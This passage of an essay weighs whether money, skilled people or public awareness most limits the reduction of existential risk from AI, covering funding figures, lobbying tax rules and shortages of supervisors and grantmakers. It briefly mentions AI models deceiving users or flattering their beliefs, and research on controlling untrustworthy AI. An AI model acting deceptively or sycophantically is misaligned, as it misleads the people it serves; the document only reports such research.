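# Money, Talent or Public Awareness: What Most Limits the Reduction of Existential Risk from AI

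## What the dispute is about and how a binding constraint is found

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and AI companies work to reduce it. Some study how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, some test models for dangerous abilities, and others draft rules for governments to adopt. Philanthropists, several of whom have fortunes from technology, pay for much of the work done outside the companies.

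People working to reduce existential risk from AI disagree about what most limits their progress. Some say it is money, because good projects go unfunded or start years late. Others say it is skilled people, because donors have more to give than the available researchers, managers and policy specialists can use well. A third group says too few researchers, officials and citizens take the danger seriously, so nobody is willing to act on sound research and policy proposals. Some people warn against trying to fix that by spreading alarm, which can start a race in which developers or states give up safety for speed because they fear a rival will get there first. The people who give this warning worry most about alarm that comes late.

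These views lead donors to fund different things. A donor who thinks skilled people are scarce will pay for training programmes, while one who sees governments as the obstacle will fund briefings and lobbying. A donor who fears that publicity would speed up a race to build AI may refuse to fund it.

### Awareness, concern, salience and political will

Arguments about public awareness often go wrong because "awareness" can mean four different things. Awareness in the strict sense means having encountered and understood the argument that AI could be catastrophic, whether or not one accepts it. Concern means saying one is worried about AI when a pollster asks. Salience is how high an issue ranks when people name, without prompting, what matters to them. Political will is the willingness of those who set and enforce policy to make sacrifices to reduce the risk.

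A legislator might understand a briefing on AI catastrophe and tell a pollster that she is worried, but name housing as the issue that matters most to her. A month later, she might vote against a safety bill because a large employer in her district opposes it. She would have awareness and concern, but the issue would have little salience for her, and she would have shown no political will on this bill. Political will can also exist without public salience, as when a few determined ministers push a law through while most voters are thinking about something else. A poll that finds widespread worry is therefore evidence of concern, and anyone who cites it to show that governments are ready to act needs a further argument.

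*Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a 2018 article from 80,000 Hours, draws part of this distinction. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice nonprofit within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The article's list of possible bottlenecks has separate entries for political capital and "awareness & support", but the second entry combines how many people know about an issue with how many care about it and how influential those people are.

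### A method from development economics

In policy, the idea of a binding constraint is best known from the study of poor countries. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that governments with limited political and administrative capacity should find the obstacle whose removal would do most for growth and start there, rather than work through long lists of reforms. For AI, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would do most to reduce existential risk, given the present supply of the other inputs. Finding it means comparing marginal values, or how much one more unit of each input (a dollar, a researcher, a briefing) would reduce the risk.

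How would anyone recognise such a constraint? Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, set out four signs:

- The input commands a high price.
- Results improve when its supply grows.
- People go to trouble to work around the shortage.
- Organisations that need little of the input do well, and those that need much of it are rare. The economists call this the test of camels and hippos, since an observer who sees only camels can infer that water is short.

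They add that scarcity is relative. If a country has few engineers but an even worse shortage of electricity, the lack of engineers is not its binding constraint.

These tests work less well for AI risk. Price is a poor signal among nonprofits, since many of their staff do not choose jobs mainly for pay. Raising salaries also costs more than it appears to. 80,000 Hours describes an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract one more person, who in effect costs double. Political will has no market price. The test of results is weaker still, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling from one year to the next, so people count papers, hires or laws instead. The remaining tests, workarounds and the pattern of who thrives, can each be interpreted in more than one way.

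### A worked example

Suppose that donors have money for 100 safety projects. The field has enough experienced researchers to supervise 60 of them, and companies or governments would adopt the results of 20. Suppose also that a project reduces risk only if it has all three things: funding, a supervisor and an adopter. The number of useful projects is then the smallest of the three numbers:

useful projects = min(100, 60, 20) = 20

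Funding a 101st project or adding a 61st supervisor achieves nothing. Each additional adopter adds one useful project until there are 60 adopters, at which point the number of supervisors becomes the limit. Under these assumptions, only one camp can be right about the binding constraint at any given time.

In practice the inputs can partly replace one another. Money can draw senior researchers out of other jobs, or pay engineers to turn a paper into something a company can install. A result with very strong evidence behind it may need less persuasion. Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which every input helps and each extra unit helps a little less than the one before. With equal weights it reads:

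useful projects = (money × supervision × adoption)^(1/3)

The same supplies of 100, 60 and 20 now yield about 49 useful projects, because plentiful money makes up for some of the shortage elsewhere. Adoption is still the scarcest input, and one more unit of it adds 0.82 of a project, compared with 0.27 for supervision. One more unit of money, which previously added nothing, now adds 0.16.

A donor also has to ask what each unit costs. The prices below are invented for illustration.

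| Input | Present supply | Projects added by one more unit | Assumed cost of that unit | Projects added per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project funding | 100 | 0.16 | $200,000 | 0.82 |
| Supervision | 60 | 0.27 | $300,000 | 0.91 |
| Adoption | 20 | 0.82 | $1,500,000 | 0.55 |

At these prices, supervision adds the most projects per dollar, project funding is a close second, and adoption comes last even though it is the scarcest. Adoption would come first if winning an adopter cost less than $900,000, and at $500,000 it would add 1.64 projects per $1 million. Two people who agree on every figure in the supply column can therefore still fund different things, because they disagree about what it costs to persuade a government or a company. It would be hard to settle that disagreement by counting researchers or dollars.

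"Money" also has two meanings in the example. It is funding for projects, which is one of the three inputs, and it is the means of buying more of the other two. More money may add nothing if it goes to further research grants, but may still help if the donor can spend it on training or lobbying.

Supervision and project funding give nearly the same return in the table, so both limit the work at once. The answer also depends on the kind of work. A company needs little persuasion to adopt a technique that makes its product more reliable, while a proposal for a licensing law has little effect until a legislature passes it. Similar organisations can also face different constraints. EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* contrasts two groups of ten staff. One has $5 million a year but cannot find a suitable hire, and the other has good applicants but, with under $1 million, cannot pay them.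 *EA doesn't have a talent gap* makes the same point about whole causes, with charities for the global poor short of money and animal advocacy short of people.

Adding more of a scarce input can do harm. Hausmann and colleagues divide the effect of easing a constraint into a direct gain and the effects on every other distortion in the economy, which can be harmful enough to outweigh the gain. For example, suppose a country has tariffs on both a finished good and its parts. Cutting only the tariff on parts draws more resources into a finished-goods industry that is already too large, and the country may end up poorer. Similarly, people who warn about races can accept that awareness is scarce and still oppose spreading it, if rivals who distrust one another would respond by speeding up.

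### How the common answer has moved

The AI safety field had little money in its first years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, found in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These figures are rough and leave out related work in mainstream computer science.

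Money was the binding constraint in at least one case. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, invited research proposals under a $10 million programme that Elon Musk had funded. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, there were more good proposals than the available money could fund, and a further grant of $1,186,000 followed.

In November 2015, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* argued that effective altruists thought too much about donations. It called a cause talent-constrained when adding a paid worker with a given skill would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that worker's salary. AI safety was one of its examples. The skills took years to acquire and few people wanted to do the research, so higher pay would not help much. The two 2015 accounts are compatible, because the funding shortage was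 real but small. The extra grant of a little over $1 million was meant to cover the good proposals that remained.

"Talent gap" then became a slogan, which 80,000 Hours corrected in 2018. It now said that fields lack people with specific skills, such as machine-learning researchers who understand the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). An organisation might be short of skills, money, both or neither, and this could change within a couple of years.

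Around 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to all effective altruist causes, a total that had grown 37% a year since 2015. The number of committed people had grown more slowly in the latest period, and the article called the result a funding overhang. It described its figures as rough and warned that one large component, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, could easily lose 80% of its value.

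FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Some people worried about the abundance of money. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* collects posts from that spring, including one about applicants who feigned interest in a cause to win a grant. By 1 September the fund had committed around $160 million, Gizmodo reported. On 10 November the fund's whole team resigned, saying it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, Fortune (2022) reported. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

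OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and AI became a subject of mass attention just as a major source of safety funding disappeared. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimated the loss at several hundred million dollars a year, relative to earlier expectations, across all the causes the fund would have supported. Meanwhile, two new funding rounds drew roughly 600 and 500 applications. Drawing mostly on word of mouth, Wentworth (2023) wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers (the people who investigate projects and decide or recommend which to fund) had for years lacked projects and people rather than money, but that this had reversed within a month or two.

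Open Philanthropy still had money, but it had too few grantmakers to assess every plausible AI proposal, and only one of them worked mainly on technical safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, was short of cash. An appeal in August 2023 and matching money from Open Philanthropy brought in about $3.3 million by mid-September. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, then judged that it was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still use more.

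In 2026, abundant funding again looked possible. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models), have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) valued the pledge at tens of billions of dollars in January, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put it at $112 billion in November, when the choice of causes was still open.

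## The case that money is still the limit

Donors have more money for AI safety than ever. People who think money is still the limit argue that the amount is tiny compared with what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify, and that much of it cannot reach the groups that most need it.

### How much would be worth spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), is the fullest attempt to answer that question with a number. It starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people alive now.

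Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount, but it suggests that people will bear large costs to avoid a risk of that size.

The 5% figure is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore builds a model that includes how well spending works. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, either everyone dies or everyone goes on to live out their lives. The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar consumed:

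s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, which multiply to 0.018, or a little under 2% of GDP.

In the full version's baseline case, half of the 1% risk would remain however much was spent. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, with each further dollar reducing the risk by less than the one before. Under these assumptions, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

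Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The initial risk varied from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that money could remove varied from none to all. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs. Spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These recommendations look too high even on Jones's assumptions. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. In the baseline case, it would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.97%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $3,400 per person. The model seems to count ten years of risk reduction but only one year of spending.

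When the full cost is counted, spending 1% of GDP to reduce the risk pays for itself if the initial risk exceeds about 2.5%. It also pays for itself at a 1% risk if survival is valued three times as highly to account for future generations, as in one of Jones's variants. A 1% risk and self-interest alone do not justify the spending, but many people who work on existential risk would accept one of the two conditions that do. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

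### What donors actually give

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. According to its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and organising to bring new people into the work). It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

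Coefficient's public grant lists give a higher total for 2025, about $400 million. This is probably because they include all published grants from two of its funds, which also pay for AI policy and work on other global catastrophes. The lists leave out unpublished grants, so neither figure is a complete total for AI.

The table uses the figure from the grant lists. The other amounts are rough estimates from funders' announcements, websites and job advertisements.

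| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Adviser to large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit |
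| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | New fund backed by Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Open platform for small, fast grants |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 |

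The columns add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with a little double counting because some funders give through others. The OpenAI Foundation's entry is especially uncertain. The foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and the $250 million is a guess at the share for "AI resilience", which includes cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's resources are far larger than its grants so far. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

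Even the 2026 total is only about $5 per American, while 1% of GDP would be $850. The comparison is unfair in that it leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. But even if Jones's 1% were ten times too high, donors would be giving only about a sixteenth of the justified amount.

If the assumptions about risk and effectiveness are right, a gap of that size shows that society spends too little, but not that money is the binding constraint this year. Jones models only one input and assumes that someone will be available to do the work the money pays for.

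Coefficient's experience suggests that large sums can still be put to use, although it says it is limited mainly by staff time. It expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. It has encouraged groups it funds to ask for more money for computing power and for salaries high enough to attract the best candidates. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. A new alignment organisation called Resolution received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.

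### The Anthropic windfall

Far more money may be on its way. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares sold at $83 and opened at $111.50. At the offer price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, and the founders' $112 billion pledge was more than 60 times what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

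In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The company told reporters that the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' gifts of shares together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

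How much of this will go towards existential risk, and when, is unclear. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's stock market filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable and leaves their timing and recipients open. Sataua valued the pledges at about $79 billion, based on the last private share price. The offer price raised that value by about 40% within a month, and a fall in the share price could reduce it as quickly. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company fund needed shareholder approval after the listing, according to Gamboa (2026) in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*.

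The fund may also do little for AI safety. Anthropic's main example of how it might use the money is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, perhaps through direct payments. The company plans to keep its safety research in-house because that research also has commercial value. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The founders' priorities are also broader than safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, outlined the pledge in a January 2026 essay that warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

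Other causes are preparing for the same money. Pollard writes that charities that give cash to poor households and those that study the welfare of wild animals are hoping for it, and quotes the philosopher Peter Singer calling it a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but that he has found few technology executives who managed to give away most of their fortunes.

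Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would match everything the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

The prospect of a windfall strengthens the case for giving now. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient considers money received today worth more than money that arrives in two years. By the same reasoning, an individual donor's gift does more good before a large influx of money than after it. But a nonprofit that expands by relying on unpaid pledges takes a serious risk, as those that had counted on FTX's money learned in 2022.

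### Lobbying and advocacy

The shortage of money is easiest to see in advocacy. Under US tax law, gifts to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary kind of charity, are tax-deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. Most private foundations cannot give much to a 501(c)(4), and neither can many donor-advised funds (accounts in which donors set money aside for charity) or employer gift-matching programs.

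*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that individual donors should move their gifts from research charities to lobbying groups. It reports that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) for AI safety spent $310,000. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the industry's total covers every AI issue, not just safety, but safety groups still have far less to spend.

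The tax rules make the switch less costly than it sounds. Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3):

- The first 0.5% of income given, $25,000, earns no deduction.
- The remaining $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax, or $341,250.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

The donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same personal cost. That would be the better gift if each dollar did more than about 1.5 times as much good there as at a 501(c)(3). Donors who give less than 0.5% of their income get no tax advantage from choosing a 501(c)(3).

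The imbalance also shows up in jobs. In 2025 a staff member at the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, used public websites and LinkedIn to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. The count came to the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. It left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors, and the centre's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. Researchers also do some advocacy, but even with a generous allowance for that, the ratio is still nearly three to one.

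The argument behind the count is that governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so a field with more researchers than advocates has its priorities wrong. This is persuasive if good proposals already exist and only need promoting, but weaker if advocates would end up pushing for badly designed laws. We can't tell from the ratio which is true, and the person who made the count had an obvious interest in the result.

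The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of money. Over two years it had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, drafted a model licensing law and persuaded three offices to change their bills, according to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an account by a former employee. The former employee estimates that direct advocacy receives about 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or some $20 million a year, but that the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

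The centre's failure is weaker evidence of a general shortage of money than it first appears. The former employee says it hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lost two founding members early. People who knew the funders blamed these problems more than any prejudice against advocacy, and other lobbying groups got started without obvious difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, received $3 million from Coefficient in 2024. Funders were also wary because advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that is hard to repeal. If they had the money but judged the work too risky, the centre's shortage did not extend to the whole field.

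Better evidence comes from people who want to do the work but cannot find anyone to pay them. In a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, someone with five or six years of lobbying experience and good government contacts in the UK reported seeing only one or two suitable openings in six to twelve months of searching. One would expect this if money were scarcer than people. But one comment is weak evidence, and some readers of the former employee's account thought the real shortage was of advocates funders could trust.

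Another commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that tax status is not the main problem, because advocacy charities with 501(c)(3) status also struggle to raise money. Even lobbying groups are not all equally short of money. A commenter who advises donors noted in the discussion of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* that one recommended group already had funding for most of 2026, though it still seemed a good place to give more.

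### Small groups and second funders

Small projects may also struggle to get funding, because the largest funder, Coefficient, tends to make large grants. Its 226 listed grants in 2025 averaged nearly $1.8 million each, while Manifund's 234 averaged about $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, is in a transitional period and may pay late. Other funders are beginning to fill this gap. BlueDot began making grants to individuals and new projects in 2026, and Lightcone Commons plans four funding rounds a year.

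Established groups can depend too heavily on a single donor. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from the foundation behind Coefficient, and that many organisations received about 80% of their budgets from it. By then Coefficient had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. When a funder of that size withdraws from an area, the groups in it may be unable to find another, however much money the field has in total.

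Coefficient accepts that this is a problem. In 2025 it published an appeal for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* It has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as its main backer's marginal grants. If that is right, money is still scarce for projects its backer cannot or will not fund. Part of the remaining delay comes from a shortage of grantmakers, which money alone does not fix.

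### Can AI company money pay for independent work?

The obvious new donors are people who own shares in AI companies, and critics fear that their money will favour those companies. This could happen even if few of them acted in bad faith, because donors tend to support people who share their outlook, and many of Anthropic's staff already know the researchers they would be funding. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient, expects the money to favour groups that test models or study alignment, with much less going to groups such as PauseAI, which wants development to stop.

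The fear extends to Coefficient, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Pollard reported that, according to a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from them personally. That removes a private motive, but the money available for grants is still tied to Anthropic's share price. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, since its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation together account for about 70% of expected AI safety grants in 2026.

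Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the worry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees have given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four such candidates. So people with a financial interest in the company do fund efforts to regulate the industry, though this doesn't show that they would fund a campaign to halt Anthropic's own work.

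The conflict of interest is most serious for organisations that check the companies' claims. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might do the reviewing.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large AI companies.

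A group with rules like METR's gains less from a boom in AI shares than its peers. It may have to compete for staff with organisations that the boom has made rich, while looking for donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere.

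## The case that skilled people are the limit

Money helps AI safety only when someone decides where it should go and someone else has the skill to do the work. People who see talent as the limit argue that the field has too few skilled people at almost every stage, so most extra donations would sit unspent.

### How a gift becomes research

Suppose a donor sets aside $10 million for better tests of whether AI systems deceive their users. Four kinds of people have to act before the tests exist:

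1. A grantmaker finds a project. Sometimes an applicant sends a plan, and the grantmaker checks references, suggests changes and recommends it to senior colleagues. At other times the grantmaker notices that nobody is working on a problem, writes a plan and looks for someone to lead it, which takes far longer. If no grantmaker has time, the money stays in the account.
2. A founder turns the plan into an organisation. Without a founder, even a good plan stays on paper.
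3. Senior researchers choose the questions and supervise junior staff. Each can supervise only a few people well, so an organisation that hires too fast gets worse work.
4. Junior researchers write the code and run the experiments. Plenty of people want these jobs, but somebody has to create and supervise them.

A shortage of senior researchers leaves money unspent and junior researchers unemployed. The field can therefore reject hundreds of applicants for junior jobs and still have a severe shortage of people.

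### Too few people who can supervise

The main evidence comes from MATS Research, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In late 2025 it held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. It concluded that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others, even when they had the money to grow.

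The shortage of supervisors changes whom organisations hire. An organisation with no time to train people wants only those who can already work alone, and it can't risk a bad hire. It therefore gives more weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate than to degrees, interviews or even publications. This shuts out able people who don't know the right referees. It also shows employers going to real trouble to avoid needing supervisors, the kind of workaround that Santos and Hani treat as a sign of scarcity.

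Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring, so more supervisors would not help them.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed roughly three years of published writing on hiring by people in the field, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of this year's fellows stayed and each supervisor could manage four of them (an assumed number), the field would need 400 to 500 supervisors for a single year's fellows. By one estimate, it has only a few thousand researchers. The 80% figure is probably too high for less prestigious programmes, but even half as many fellows would be a lot for the field to supervise.

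The MATS findings are impressions from conversations. They don't show how many jobs were unfilled or what salary would have filled them, and few of the interviews covered governance. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since it trains researchers and ended its report by asking for donations. Still, a shortage of mentors is not an especially convenient finding for a programme that supplies junior researchers.

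Zurek's review reached the same conclusion about senior researchers, but it isn't independent confirmation. Zurek had been in the field for four months and acknowledges relying heavily on posts by MATS and by Coefficient's grantmakers. The review also lists information missing from the public record, including current hiring needs at policy organisations and at funders other than Coefficient, and a reliable count of people working full time on AI safety, without which nobody can say how large the shortage is.

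Policy groups seem to want a different kind of experience. According to MATS, many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, and much of that can be learned only by working there. Some jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, or holding a particular citizenship. But the UK lobbyist who commented on *Stop donating to AI safety research* had such experience and found few openings, so some policy groups may be short of money rather than people.

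Higher salaries can increase the supply of supervisors, but slowly. They can attract experienced researchers from universities and from commercial work at AI companies, but newcomers need time to learn the subject, and a junior researcher needs years to become a good supervisor. If one safety group hires a supervisor from another, the field gains little.

### Managers, operators and founders

Research fellowships do little to fill the jobs that keep an organisation running. In April 2026, Kairos, which supports student AI safety groups, and Constellation, which provides workspace and training, counted about 20 research fellowships and about seven programmes for everyone else, including future programme managers, operations staff, recruiters, communications specialists and founders. They expected the fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year and the other programmes about 300.

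Kairos and Constellation estimate that the present workforce consists of a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. The mix of trainees roughly matches this, so the count alone does not show a shortage. Recruitment results are better evidence. The two organisations report that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract five or fewer qualified applicants out of hundreds of applications. These figures come from their own experience and from anecdotes. They published them to announce a three-month residency for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

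Employers probably find so few good candidates among hundreds because they want an unusual combination of qualities. Zurek found that organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from almost anywhere, but want people who run programmes to know AI safety well and to care about it. Senior people from business rarely do, and most committed people already in the field lack senior experience. One reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people who know how to build organisations, and that AI safety groups may be looking in the wrong places. If that is right, employers could relieve part of the shortage by changing where they search.

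Rewards matter too. Zurek, who was training as a generalist, argues that running an AI safety organisation often brings little more pay or status than doing research, and considerably more risk. Donors could raise the pay. There is least evidence about founders. Zurek found no solid data showing that there are too few, and guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year.

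Despite the weak data, the gap is worth taking seriously because one missing manager can hold back many researchers. A capable head of operations may let an organisation hire several more people. Outsiders may not notice the vacancy, because a researcher can end up managing the organisation out of a sense of duty.

People who can protect AI systems from theft and attack are also in short supply. Zurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half the openings at AI companies called for information-security skills. Few programmes prepare people for this work.

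### What one more grantmaker is worth

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The estimate was rough and took 20 minutes. If funders give about $1.8 billion in 2026, each grantmaker would handle an average of $30 million to $60 million.

Coefficient made a similar claim in May, while advertising for staff. It wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient also said it often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

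The hire's value in avoiding delay is less than the advertised $30 million, because the money would still be there a year later. If a year's delay makes a grant 20% less useful, delaying $30 million does as much damage as losing $6 million. That is still many times a salary, and it leaves out any benefit from choosing better grants. The right percentage depends on how soon one expects AI to become dangerous.

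Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, questioned whether staff were the obstacle. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: METR; MATS; Palisade and Apollo, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard to do well, the fund is causing harm and should stop.

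The Coefficient employee who had written the advertisement gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money:

- The group wants to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- More money would do some good, but less than Coefficient's other options.
- The group has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient cannot reassess every group every few months.
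- The group is waiting for Coefficient to review it.

The employee suggested that in other cases Alexander might not know that a group had just won a large grant. The new staff would also spend most of their time planning and creating organisations, which takes longer than assessing applications.

Only the waiting list and the infrequent reviews point to a shortage of grantmakers. A group that wants a second funder needs money from somewhere other than Coefficient, so more staff at Coefficient would not meet that need. And if Coefficient turns down a useful project because it has better ones, its money is scarce too, since a foundation with more money than it could use would pay for anything that did some good.

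The exchange therefore counts against treating money and people as rival explanations. Coefficient can be short of both, and the argument that it lacks staff is most convincing for organisations that do not exist yet. Alexander's five suggested groups already have records to judge, and his suggestions total $50 million, more than the minimum Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct in a year. A funder could support such groups with little staff time by making larger and longer grants, or by hiring temporary reviewers, but it would make more mistakes. The Coefficient employee suspected that people with more time and context would have turned down some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants.

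Money can also pay for more grantmakers, within limits. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, according to Zurek, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. Coefficient has often hired successfully straight out of university, but says it needs more experienced managers before it can take on many more people. Part of its problem is a lack of senior people to supervise the rest, which MATS also found in research.

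### Can money buy AI labour instead?

If AI agents could do the work, donors could pay for them by the hour and much of the shortage would disappear. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the most encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they believe. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeatedly training a small model, checking its scores on public tests and sharing the results. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method.

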